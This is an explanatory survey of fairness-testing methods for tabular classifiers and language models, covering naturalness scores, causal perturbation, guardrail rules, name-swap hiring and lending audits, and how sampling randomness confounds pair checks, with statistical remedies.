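*Latent Imitator* measures how realistic a collection of instances is by comparing it with the original dataset in two ways and averaging the results. The first comparison covers the distribution of each attribute separately. For example, if 30% of real applicants have collateral but 50% of generated ones do, collateral scores 80%. The second covers how each pair of attributes varies together. A collection that matched the dataset in both respects would score 100%.

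The table gives averages over seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Each tester had up to an hour per network to find discriminatory instances, but had no time limit when generating the instances for the naturalness score.

| Tester | Access | Naturalness | Instances found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic Generation | Black-box | 48.6% | 8,121 |
| ExpGA | Black-box | 55.3% | 49,981 |
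| Aequitas | Black-box | 58.3% | 2,451 |
| EIDIG | White-box | 69.0% | 8,222 |
| ADF | White-box | 69.1% | 7,987 |
| NeuronFair | White-box | 69.4% | 8,301 |
| Latent Imitator | Black-box | 81.3% | 149,711 |

Latent Imitator scored at least 80% in every setting, while all other testers stayed below 75%. Measurements of distance to real records, and of how easily a classifier could spot the generated records, gave the same ranking of Latent Imitator, white-box testers and older black-box testers.

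The score describes the collection as a whole, so it doesn't show whether each person could exist. The Adult data have 13 attributes, which form 78 pairs. A few female husbands would lower the score for one of those pairs and barely affect the average. The published algorithm also saves only the generated person, so the score apparently leaves out the changed copy, which is more likely to be impossible.

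A perfectly realistic collection would not score 100% either, because people affected by discrimination can differ from the rest of the population. In the loan model, every applicant without collateral who is affected by discrimination has an income of exactly 5, so even a collection of only real applicants affected by discrimination would have an unusual distribution of incomes.

### Speed and repair

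Latent Imitator found three times as many discriminatory instances as ExpGA and 18 times as many as NeuronFair. Much of this lead seems to come from speed. Three of its seven runs ended before the one-hour limit, apparently because they had used all of their million tests. If so, the 164,569 instances it found for gender in German Credit give a success rate of about 16%, only slightly above the 14.09% for random inputs. For gender in the medical survey, the rate was about 11%, compared with 7.78% for random inputs. These rates are rough because the counts may exclude repeats. The experiment did not include Themis or any other purely random tester.

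Latent Imitator's lead was smaller on random forests of 100 trees, where it found 2.5 times as many instances as ExpGA and 2.2 times as many as Symbolic Generation. On the medical survey, it found nearly the same number as Symbolic Generation.

The case for realistic instances is stronger in retraining. *Latent Imitator* reports an experiment that added instances from each tester to the training data, each time equal in number to 30% of the dataset. For race on Adult, the share of discriminatory dataset records fell from 16.3% to 8.6% with instances from Latent Imitator, but only to 13.1% with NeuronFair's and 16.0% with ExpGA's. Average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Latent Imitator's instances also start from a million points spread across the latent space, while the other testers produce many neighbours of the same seeds, so some of the benefit may come from variety rather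 than realism.

### How causal relations steer the search

In October 2025, Du and Chen proposed a different way to account for relationships between attributes. Their framework, CausalFT, extends existing testers such as ADF and ExpGA. It looks for the attribute that the protected attribute influences most, then treats the two together during the search.

CausalFT first estimates a causal graph, which has arrows from each attribute to the attributes it influences. It uses LiNGAM, an algorithm that infers the direction of the arrows from data, assuming that effects are linear. From this graph, it selects a partner attribute, the one with the strongest estimated effect among those that the protected attribute directly influences and that in turn influence the outcome. On Adult, the partner attribute is marital status for age, household role for gender, and native country for race. In a dataset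 of law students, the partner for race is the law school admission test score, with an estimated effect of 4.75, about twice that of the next attribute.

The search then goes as follows:

1. Form a pair of people who may differ in both the protected attribute and its partner.
2. Let the existing tester change the other attributes, within the range of values in the data, while these two stay fixed.
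3. If the decisions differ but so do both attributes, look in the test data for a record that matches either person in everything except the protected attribute.
4. If this record gets a different decision from the person it matches, keep the new pair. If there is no such record, discard the person.

Suppose gender influences collateral in the loan data. CausalFT might compare an applicant with gender 0 and no collateral to one with gender 1 and collateral, both with an income of 5 and a debt of 2. The model refuses the first and approves the second, but collateral could be the reason. If the test data also contain an applicant with gender 1, no collateral, and the same income and debt, the tester can compare this applicant with the refused one. The model approves this applicant, who differs from the refused one only in gender, so gender must be the reason.

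In experiments, between 13% and 23% of the pairs that CausalFT generated failed the strict definition at first, and CausalFT could repair about four fifths of these.

### Does the causal graph make people more plausible?

A causal graph can be stable but wrong. When Du and Chen re-estimated the graph on resampled data, two versions differed by only 1.6 arrows on average. But in their graph for the Adult dataset, age influences marital status, which in turn influences gender, and the second link is wrong because marital status does not affect gender. The graph may still show which attributes belong together, which is all the search needs, but it is weak evidence about causes.

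The repair step also works against plausibility for husbands and wives. Household role is the partner attribute for gender, so CausalFT can sensibly compare a male husband with a female wife. It then rejects the pair because two attributes differ. Repairing the pair would require a female husband or a male wife, who should not appear in accurate data.

Du and Chen's main safeguard is a rule that every final pair must include a record from the test data, but their results are hard to reconcile with it. German Credit has 1,000 records, 300 of them for testing. If gender has two values, those 300 records and their copies with gender changed make at most 600 people. Du and Chen report a success rate of 33.1% for NeuronFair with CausalFT, which implies 3,310 discriminatory instances among 10,000 inputs. Either the experiments applied the rule less strictly than the paper describes or the counts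 include other pairs. Du and Chen did not measure naturalness, so there is no direct evidence that causal perturbation produces more realistic people.

They did measure how much it helps testers find discrimination. Across six testers, four kinds of model and eight datasets, CausalFT improved the result in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons. The gains were often small, as these success rates for gender on Adult with a five-layer network show:

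| Tester | Without CausalFT | With CausalFT |
|---|---|---|
| ADF | 27.2% | 28.4% |
| EIDIG | 30.8% | 30.1% |
| NeuronFair | 32.5% | 36.1% |
| Symbolic Generation | 22.6% | 24.8% |
| ExpGA | 26.7% | 24.9% |
| BREAM | 25.0% | 26.6% |

The average rose by one percentage point, and two of the six testers did worse. One of the larger gains came on a Dutch census dataset, where NeuronFair found 3,440 instances with CausalFT and 3,020 without it. Two thirds of the 1,296 comparisons concern gaps between groups of generated people. These gaps depend on which people the tester generates and do not estimate a gap in any real population.

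Choosing the partner by causal effect worked better than choosing it by correlation in 831 comparisons and about equally well in 432. In six of the 18 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, both methods chose the same partner. CausalFT added at most about 270 seconds to a run.

### When the pair check changes too little

Changing a person's sex without changing the attributes that depend on it can produce a female husband. Changing only the protected attribute can also hide discrimination. A model that never reads that attribute passes every pair check, but it may still discriminate through a proxy, an attribute such as postcode that carries much of the same information.

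A variant of the example loan model shows how this happens. The district where the applicant lives, coded 0 or 1, takes the place of gender in both approval rules. The protected attribute is now ethnicity, which the model does not read. Suppose incomes, debts and collateral are spread evenly in both districts, but most people of each ethnic group live in different ones:

| Ethnic group | Live in district 0 | Live in district 1 | Approved |
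|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 51% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 59% |

The model approves 50% of applicants in district 0 and 60% in district 1, as it did for genders 0 and 1 in the original, which gives the rates in the last column. Given the same finances, members of group B are approved eight percentage points more often, but a pair check on ethnicity finds no discriminatory instances, however many people it tests.

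A tester who suspects that the district is a proxy can treat it as a protected attribute. In the pair check, changing the district then changes the decision for 10% of profiles. This only works if someone has thought of the right proxy, and it doesn't show whether the lender has a good reason to use the district. Comparing approval rates between groups would reveal the gap without anyone having to name a proxy, but such a gap can also arise when the groups differ in income or debt.

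*Fairness Invariants* (August 2026) instead changes the protected attribute together with the attributes that depend on it. It uses a small hiring program that bases its decisions only on an applicant's years of experience and the rank of their college, where a lower number is better. In the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to the college rank. The program hires anyone whose college has a rank of 5 or lower, and anyone else whose years of experience minus college rank is above −5.

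An applicant with a college rank of 16 and 12 years of experience has a difference (experience minus rank) of −4 and gets the job. With the other ethnicity, the same applicant would have a college rank of 21 and a difference of −9, and would not get the job. Among 30,000 simulated applicants, 2,250 (7.5%) had a different outcome when ethnicity and college rank changed together, and a check of pairs that differ only in ethnicity would find none of them.

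Replacing "husband" with "wife" only keeps a record consistent, but changing a college rank requires an estimate of how ethnicity affects education, which could be wrong with real data. Changing the rank also involves a judgement about whether an employer should be responsible for differences that arose before anyone applied.

### Severity and rules

A list of discriminatory pairs gives equal weight to a person whose score moves from 0.49 to 0.51 and one whose score moves from 0.05 to 0.95. In December 2025, Akash and colleagues proposed ranking people by how many clearly different scores they receive across all combinations of protected values. They call a set of such scores a discrimination cluster.

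On an Adult network with 90 combinations of sex, race and age, the white-box tool HyFair found 2,245 people with more than one distinct outcome. An average of only 3.8 people per run reached the maximum of 19. Since scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.05, at most about 20 distinct outcomes are possible. The protected attributes alone could therefore move the scores of the people who reached 19 across almost the entire range, so a developer with limited time could start with them.

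The main difficulty is finding these people. Once a black-box tester has a candidate, it can count the outcomes with 90 queries, provided the model returns scores. As with an ordinary pair check, though, some of the 90 copies may be implausible. They may combine a very young age with a long career, or a sex with a household role that contradicts it, and these copies may get the most extreme scores.

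*Fairness Invariants* looks for what the affected people have in common. Its tool, Remi, labels each pair as fair or unfair and trains a decision tree to predict that label instead of the model's decision. For the hiring program, Remi produced 97 rules that cover 98% of the discriminatory instances. One rule covers 301 of these instances. It describes applicants with 12 to 15 years of experience and a college rank of about 15 to 17, whose rank would be about 18 to 23 if they had the other ethnicity. A developer can learn more from this rule than from 301 separate pairs.

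The rules can also act as guardrails. When a new applicant matches one, the system withholds its decision and passes the case to a person. This reduced discriminatory instances from 2,250 to two in the hiring program, and by 40% to 70% in neural networks trained on Adult and Bank Marketing. The model doesn't change, and the person who takes over may be biased too.

Guardrails are also less practical when the rules are inaccurate. For a program that scores the risk of reoffending, with age as the protected attribute, only 64% of the cases that one version of Remi's tree marked as unfair were actually unfair, so more than a third of the reviews would have been unnecessary.

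### Use in practice

Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024), in *From Literature to Practice*, tried to install and use 41 fairness testing tools from the research literature. They allowed two hours for each, to imitate a professional looking for a tool to use at work. Only five passed, and Themis, Aequitas, ExpGA, ADF and EIDIG were among the 36 that did not. Common obstacles were outdated programming languages, conflicts between software packages, broken links and missing instructions.

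The five that worked mostly measure or reduce unfairness in a model rather than search for discriminatory instances. Only one, Scikit-fairness, still received regular updates. None had an interface designed for running fairness tests, and all required some knowledge of programming and machine learning. A two-hour limit is strict, and researchers have run several of the excluded testers in their own experiments, so the study is better evidence of how easy the tools are to adopt than of whether they work.

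De Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed 22 professionals at a South American software company in June and July 2024. The professionals worked on four AI projects: sign language translation, prediction for the energy industry, language models in education, and facial recognition. Testing tools built for tables of personal attributes would have been of little direct use in any of these projects.

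The teams mostly improvised. One participant described altering images by changing people's shirts, positions and hands, which resembles a pair check done by hand. Others used generative adversarial networks, as Latent Imitator does, but to create examples of people missing from their data. Data scientists and programmers did most of this work, with little involvement from professional testers. Participants blamed unrepresentative data, a lack of suitable tools and metrics, and pressure to deliver quickly. The interviews covered only one company, so we can't tell from them how common these problems are elsewhere.

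## GenFair and pair checks on text and language models

The testers described so far change values in a table, where gender is one column with a fixed list of values. In text, a tester first has to find the words that refer to the protected attribute. "Black" may describe a person or a coat, and gender can be indicated by "he", "actress" or a first name as well as by "male" and "female". *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, which extends ADF to text, relies on manually written lists of protected words, including one with 160 countries, but acknowledges that listing every form is nearly impossible.

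Changing the remaining words is also harder than changing numbers. Income can be raised by one, but no word comes one step after "many". Neural networks usually read each word as a vector, a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together. Most points between these vectors don't correspond to any word, so a constraint solver like the one in Symbolic Generation is impractical. Replacing words completely at random doesn't work either, because each word depends on its neighbours and the sentence would soon stop making sense.

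ADF instead replaces a word with one of its ten nearest neighbours in the vector space, which are not always synonyms. In one example, the protected attribute is ethnicity and a comment mentions both "African" and "Jews". ADF replaces "Jews" with "Gypsies", chosen from a list that also contains "Christians" and "Nazis". The new comment is a discriminatory instance because replacing "African" with another ethnicity now changes the network's decision, but the comment's meaning is no longer the same as the original's.

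### Random synonyms against gradients

ADF's text experiments used networks that label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They covered 16 settings, combining two collections of comments, two types of network and four protected attributes (country, ethnicity, race and religion). The experiments compared ADF with a search that picks both the word and its replacement at random. This comparison isolates the effect of guidance better than the tabular comparison with Aequitas does.

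Both searches began with up to 1,000 seed comments containing a protected word and made up to 1,000 local changes from each. The number of local tests implies that 692 of the seeds were discriminatory before any change, so the counts below include them.

| | Random changes | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds, all settings | 1,213 | 2,797 |
| Average local success rate | 82.69% | 91.7% |
| Discriminatory instances, all settings | 962,025 | 2,472,248 |

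On average across the settings, ADF found 2.68 times as many instances. Its local success rate was only 1.11 times as high, so most of the lead came from testing 2.38 times as many distinct texts. It tested more texts because its global search supplied more than twice as many seeds.

Gradients therefore helped mainly in finding the first cases. Near a known case, a random synonym usually worked, probably because a single word rarely decides the outcome in a comment of about 80 words. The random search also reached 5,000 instances sooner in 10 of the 16 settings, because computing gradients through a long text takes time.

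The similarity of the instances also contributes to the high success rates. In the example above, the next instance ADF finds differs only in having "several" instead of "many".

### How GenFair builds its tests

GenFair, which Srinivasan and Abdel (2025), in *GenFair*, designed for language models, writes its own prompts and needs only the model's answers. It works as follows:

1. **Fill in templates.** Fifteen handwritten templates have blanks for three attributes each, from a list that includes religion, ethnicity, occupation and income. They yield 3,000 prompts. One example describes a middle-aged Hispanic woman, a senior engineer with no children and money problems, who wants career advice.
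2. **Vary the values by class.** GenFair divides the values of each attribute into equivalence classes, groups of inputs that should lead to similar behaviour, and writes versions of the prompt with values from different classes. The engineer might become Asian or have three children.
3. **Mutate the wording.** GenFair strengthens, weakens, negates or replaces an attribute. "Financial hardship" might become "severe financial hardship".
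4. **Try extreme values.** The engineer might become young, or a beginner.
5. **Make a changed copy.** GenFair applies one of eight rules, such as removing a protected attribute or replacing it with another value.
6. **Compare the answers.** A separate classifier labels the tone of each answer, for example as happy, sad or angry. If the tones differ when the rule expects them to match, GenFair counts a fault.

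The first four steps produced 37,000 prompts, and the experiment used the first 7,000. Srinivasan and Abdel tested GPT-4.0 and LLaMA-3.0, both now several generations old. They compared GenFair with prompts made from the templates alone and with prompts from their own implementation of ASTRAEA, an older tester that builds sentences from grammar rules. The table shows the fault-detection rate, the share of prompt pairs that produced a fault.

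| Source of prompts | GPT-4.0 | LLaMA-3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GenFair | 73% | 69% |
| Templates alone | 54% | 51% |
| ASTRAEA | 39% | 36% |

A higher rate does not necessarily mean that GenFair detects more discrimination, because some of its changes should affect the answer. In one worked example, a female beginner becomes a male senior engineer, who needs different career advice regardless of gender. In the example for another rule, the nurse's gender changes, but the nurse is also no longer recognized for exceptional care, so a different tone would be appropriate.

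The rates also lack a baseline. If five tones were equally common, two unrelated answers would differ in tone 80% of the time. Srinivasan and Abdel collected one answer per prompt and did not measure how often the tone changes when the same prompt is repeated. They report the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, as 0.7 in one place and 0 in another. At 0.7, some of the faults could be chance differences between answers.

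*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents CAFFE, a tester that compares the meaning of two answers instead of their tone. A pair fails if its answers are less similar than the minimum the user sets. CAFFE detected up to 60% more fairness violations than an earlier method based on metamorphic relations.

The threshold is hard to choose, however. One pair of prompts is about how emotional sensitivity affects men's lives, with gay men in one prompt and straight men in the other. Two fair and accurate answers could differ a good deal, and might well fail at the 0.9 threshold that Parziale and colleagues used in their evaluation. A tester could at least check how similar two answers to the same prompt usually are before setting the threshold.

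### Names in hiring and mortgage prompts

Comparing answers is easier when the model has to say yes or no. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models whether to invite job applicants to a phone screen. They used about 6,000 real US job postings and wrote four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. Each model judged 24,024 pairs at temperature 0. The table shows results for five of the models.

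| Model | Only the White-named applicant invited | Only the Black-named applicant invited | Pairs with different decisions | Gap in invitation rates (White minus Black) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 points |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 points |
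| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 points |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that clearly favoured White names. Of the other 13, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Two of those nine results are no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing many models. In a separate gender test of 13 models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, ten models favoured women and two showed no clear gap. The panel has only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation as a whole.

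In the pair check, GPT-5.4-mini changed its decision for more pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but its gap was smaller because the changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out. All 1,775 of its differing pairs would meet the definition of individual discrimination.

Some of these differences may not involve race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), another study of résumé screening, points out that names also suggest social class, region and immigration history. Swapping one White-associated name for another would show how often a name change alters the decision even when the associated race stays the same, but Gao and colleagues report no such comparison.

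*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) reports a similar test on mortgage lending. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was Black- or White-associated, and made Gemma-3-12B choose between approval and denial. Neither the approval rates nor the model's confidence showed racial bias.

They then used white-box access to compare the model's internal representations of the two groups. The representations differed, and the difference grew through most of the model's layers. When they amplified this difference and added it back in a middle layer, nearly all decisions reversed, though mainly when they shifted the representations in one direction. They amplified the difference up to 40 times, so the reversals do not show how the model treats ordinary applications.

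They also found that a second language model, which was not explicitly instructed to produce bias, could rewrite the prompt until Gemma discriminated against applicants with Black-associated names. A black-box tester who runs a pair check with one prompt and finds no discrimination may therefore find it with another prompt.

Language models also assess people who already have jobs. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions about the performance of call-centre staff, using 3,000 real transcripts. They changed details such as a worker's name, past ratings or politeness. Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the judgments changed, depending on the model. To interpret these rates, a tester has to know how often the model's judgment changes when it is given the same transcript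 again.

### When the same prompt gets different answers

The pair check relies on a model giving the same answer to the same input, but language models usually draw each word at random from the likely candidates.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for language models making clinical decisions. They had each model make six yes-or-no decisions about each of 16 invented patients, then repeated the process without changing anything. They ran their main model ten times, and pairs of runs disagreed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the average disagreement rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

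At a rate of 8.7%, 10,000 pair checks on an unbiased model would produce about 870 false discriminatory instances. Checking more protected values would produce more. Suppose a model approves an applicant with 95% probability whatever their gender, race or age. If a tester tries 90 combinations of these attributes, at least two decisions will differ 99% of the time. A local search would also increase the number of false instances, because it would keep returning to applicants for whom the model's decision is uncertain, whether or not the model is biased.

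The size of the effect can be worked out exactly. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities that the model approves the two versions of an applicant. If the tester gets one answer for each version, the chance that they differ is

p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = ½[2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)².

The first term on the right is the rate at which two runs on the same version give different outputs, averaged over the versions. The second is the square of the protected attribute's effect.

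Suppose a language model approves an applicant 50% of the time with gender 0 and 60% of the time with gender 1. The two answers will differ in 50% of pair checks. Random variation accounts for 49 of these percentage points and gender for only one, even though gender changes the chance of approval by ten points. A single pair of answers, matching or not, therefore gives almost no information about whether gender affects this applicant's chance of approval.

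### Repeated queries and statistical tests

The simplest remedy is to set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most likely word. In the clinical experiments, this removed all disagreement in three of four models that ran on a local computer. For a model on a commercial server, answers still differed in 22 of 960 comparisons. Such servers process queries in changing batches, which can alter the rounding in the calculations. The hiring study also used commercial services, so some of its differing pairs may have the same cause.

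Testing at temperature 0 can also misrepresent a system that normally runs at a higher setting. If the chance of approval is 49% for one gender and 51% for the other, the system treats them almost alike at its normal setting. At temperature 0, it would always refuse one and approve the other.

Another option is to ask the model several times and take the majority answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced their main model's disagreement rate from 8.7% to 5.3% by using five answers per decision. Voting helps least when the model's answers are evenly split.

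To show that a particular applicant is a discriminatory instance, a tester has to estimate the approval probability for each version of the applicant and test whether the two differ. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% at the 5% significance level takes about 390 answers for each version, or about 780 queries instead of two. A difference between 50% and 70% still takes about 93 answers for each version.

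Even then, if gender had no effect on any of 1,000 applicants, about 50 of them would fail the test by chance. A tester who searches through many applicants should repeat the test with new answers for each applicant the test flags.

For longer answers, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar comparison. The tester collects many answers to each version of a prompt and turns them into vectors that represent their meaning. A statistical test then measures how much the two sets differ and gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference that large.

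A tester who only wants to know whether a model favours one group can manage with one answer per version, provided there are many different cases. Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares the number of pairs that favour one group, b, with the number that favour the other, c:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The value is about 186 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.6 for GPT-5.4-mini. Random variation alone should add about equally to b and c, so it rarely produces a large value. But like a group gap, the test can miss discrimination whose effects cancel out.

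Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend combining this test with repeated runs of both versions, in random order and at the real system's settings. The tester then reports, for each type of decision, how often results differ between the two versions and how often they differ between runs of each version.
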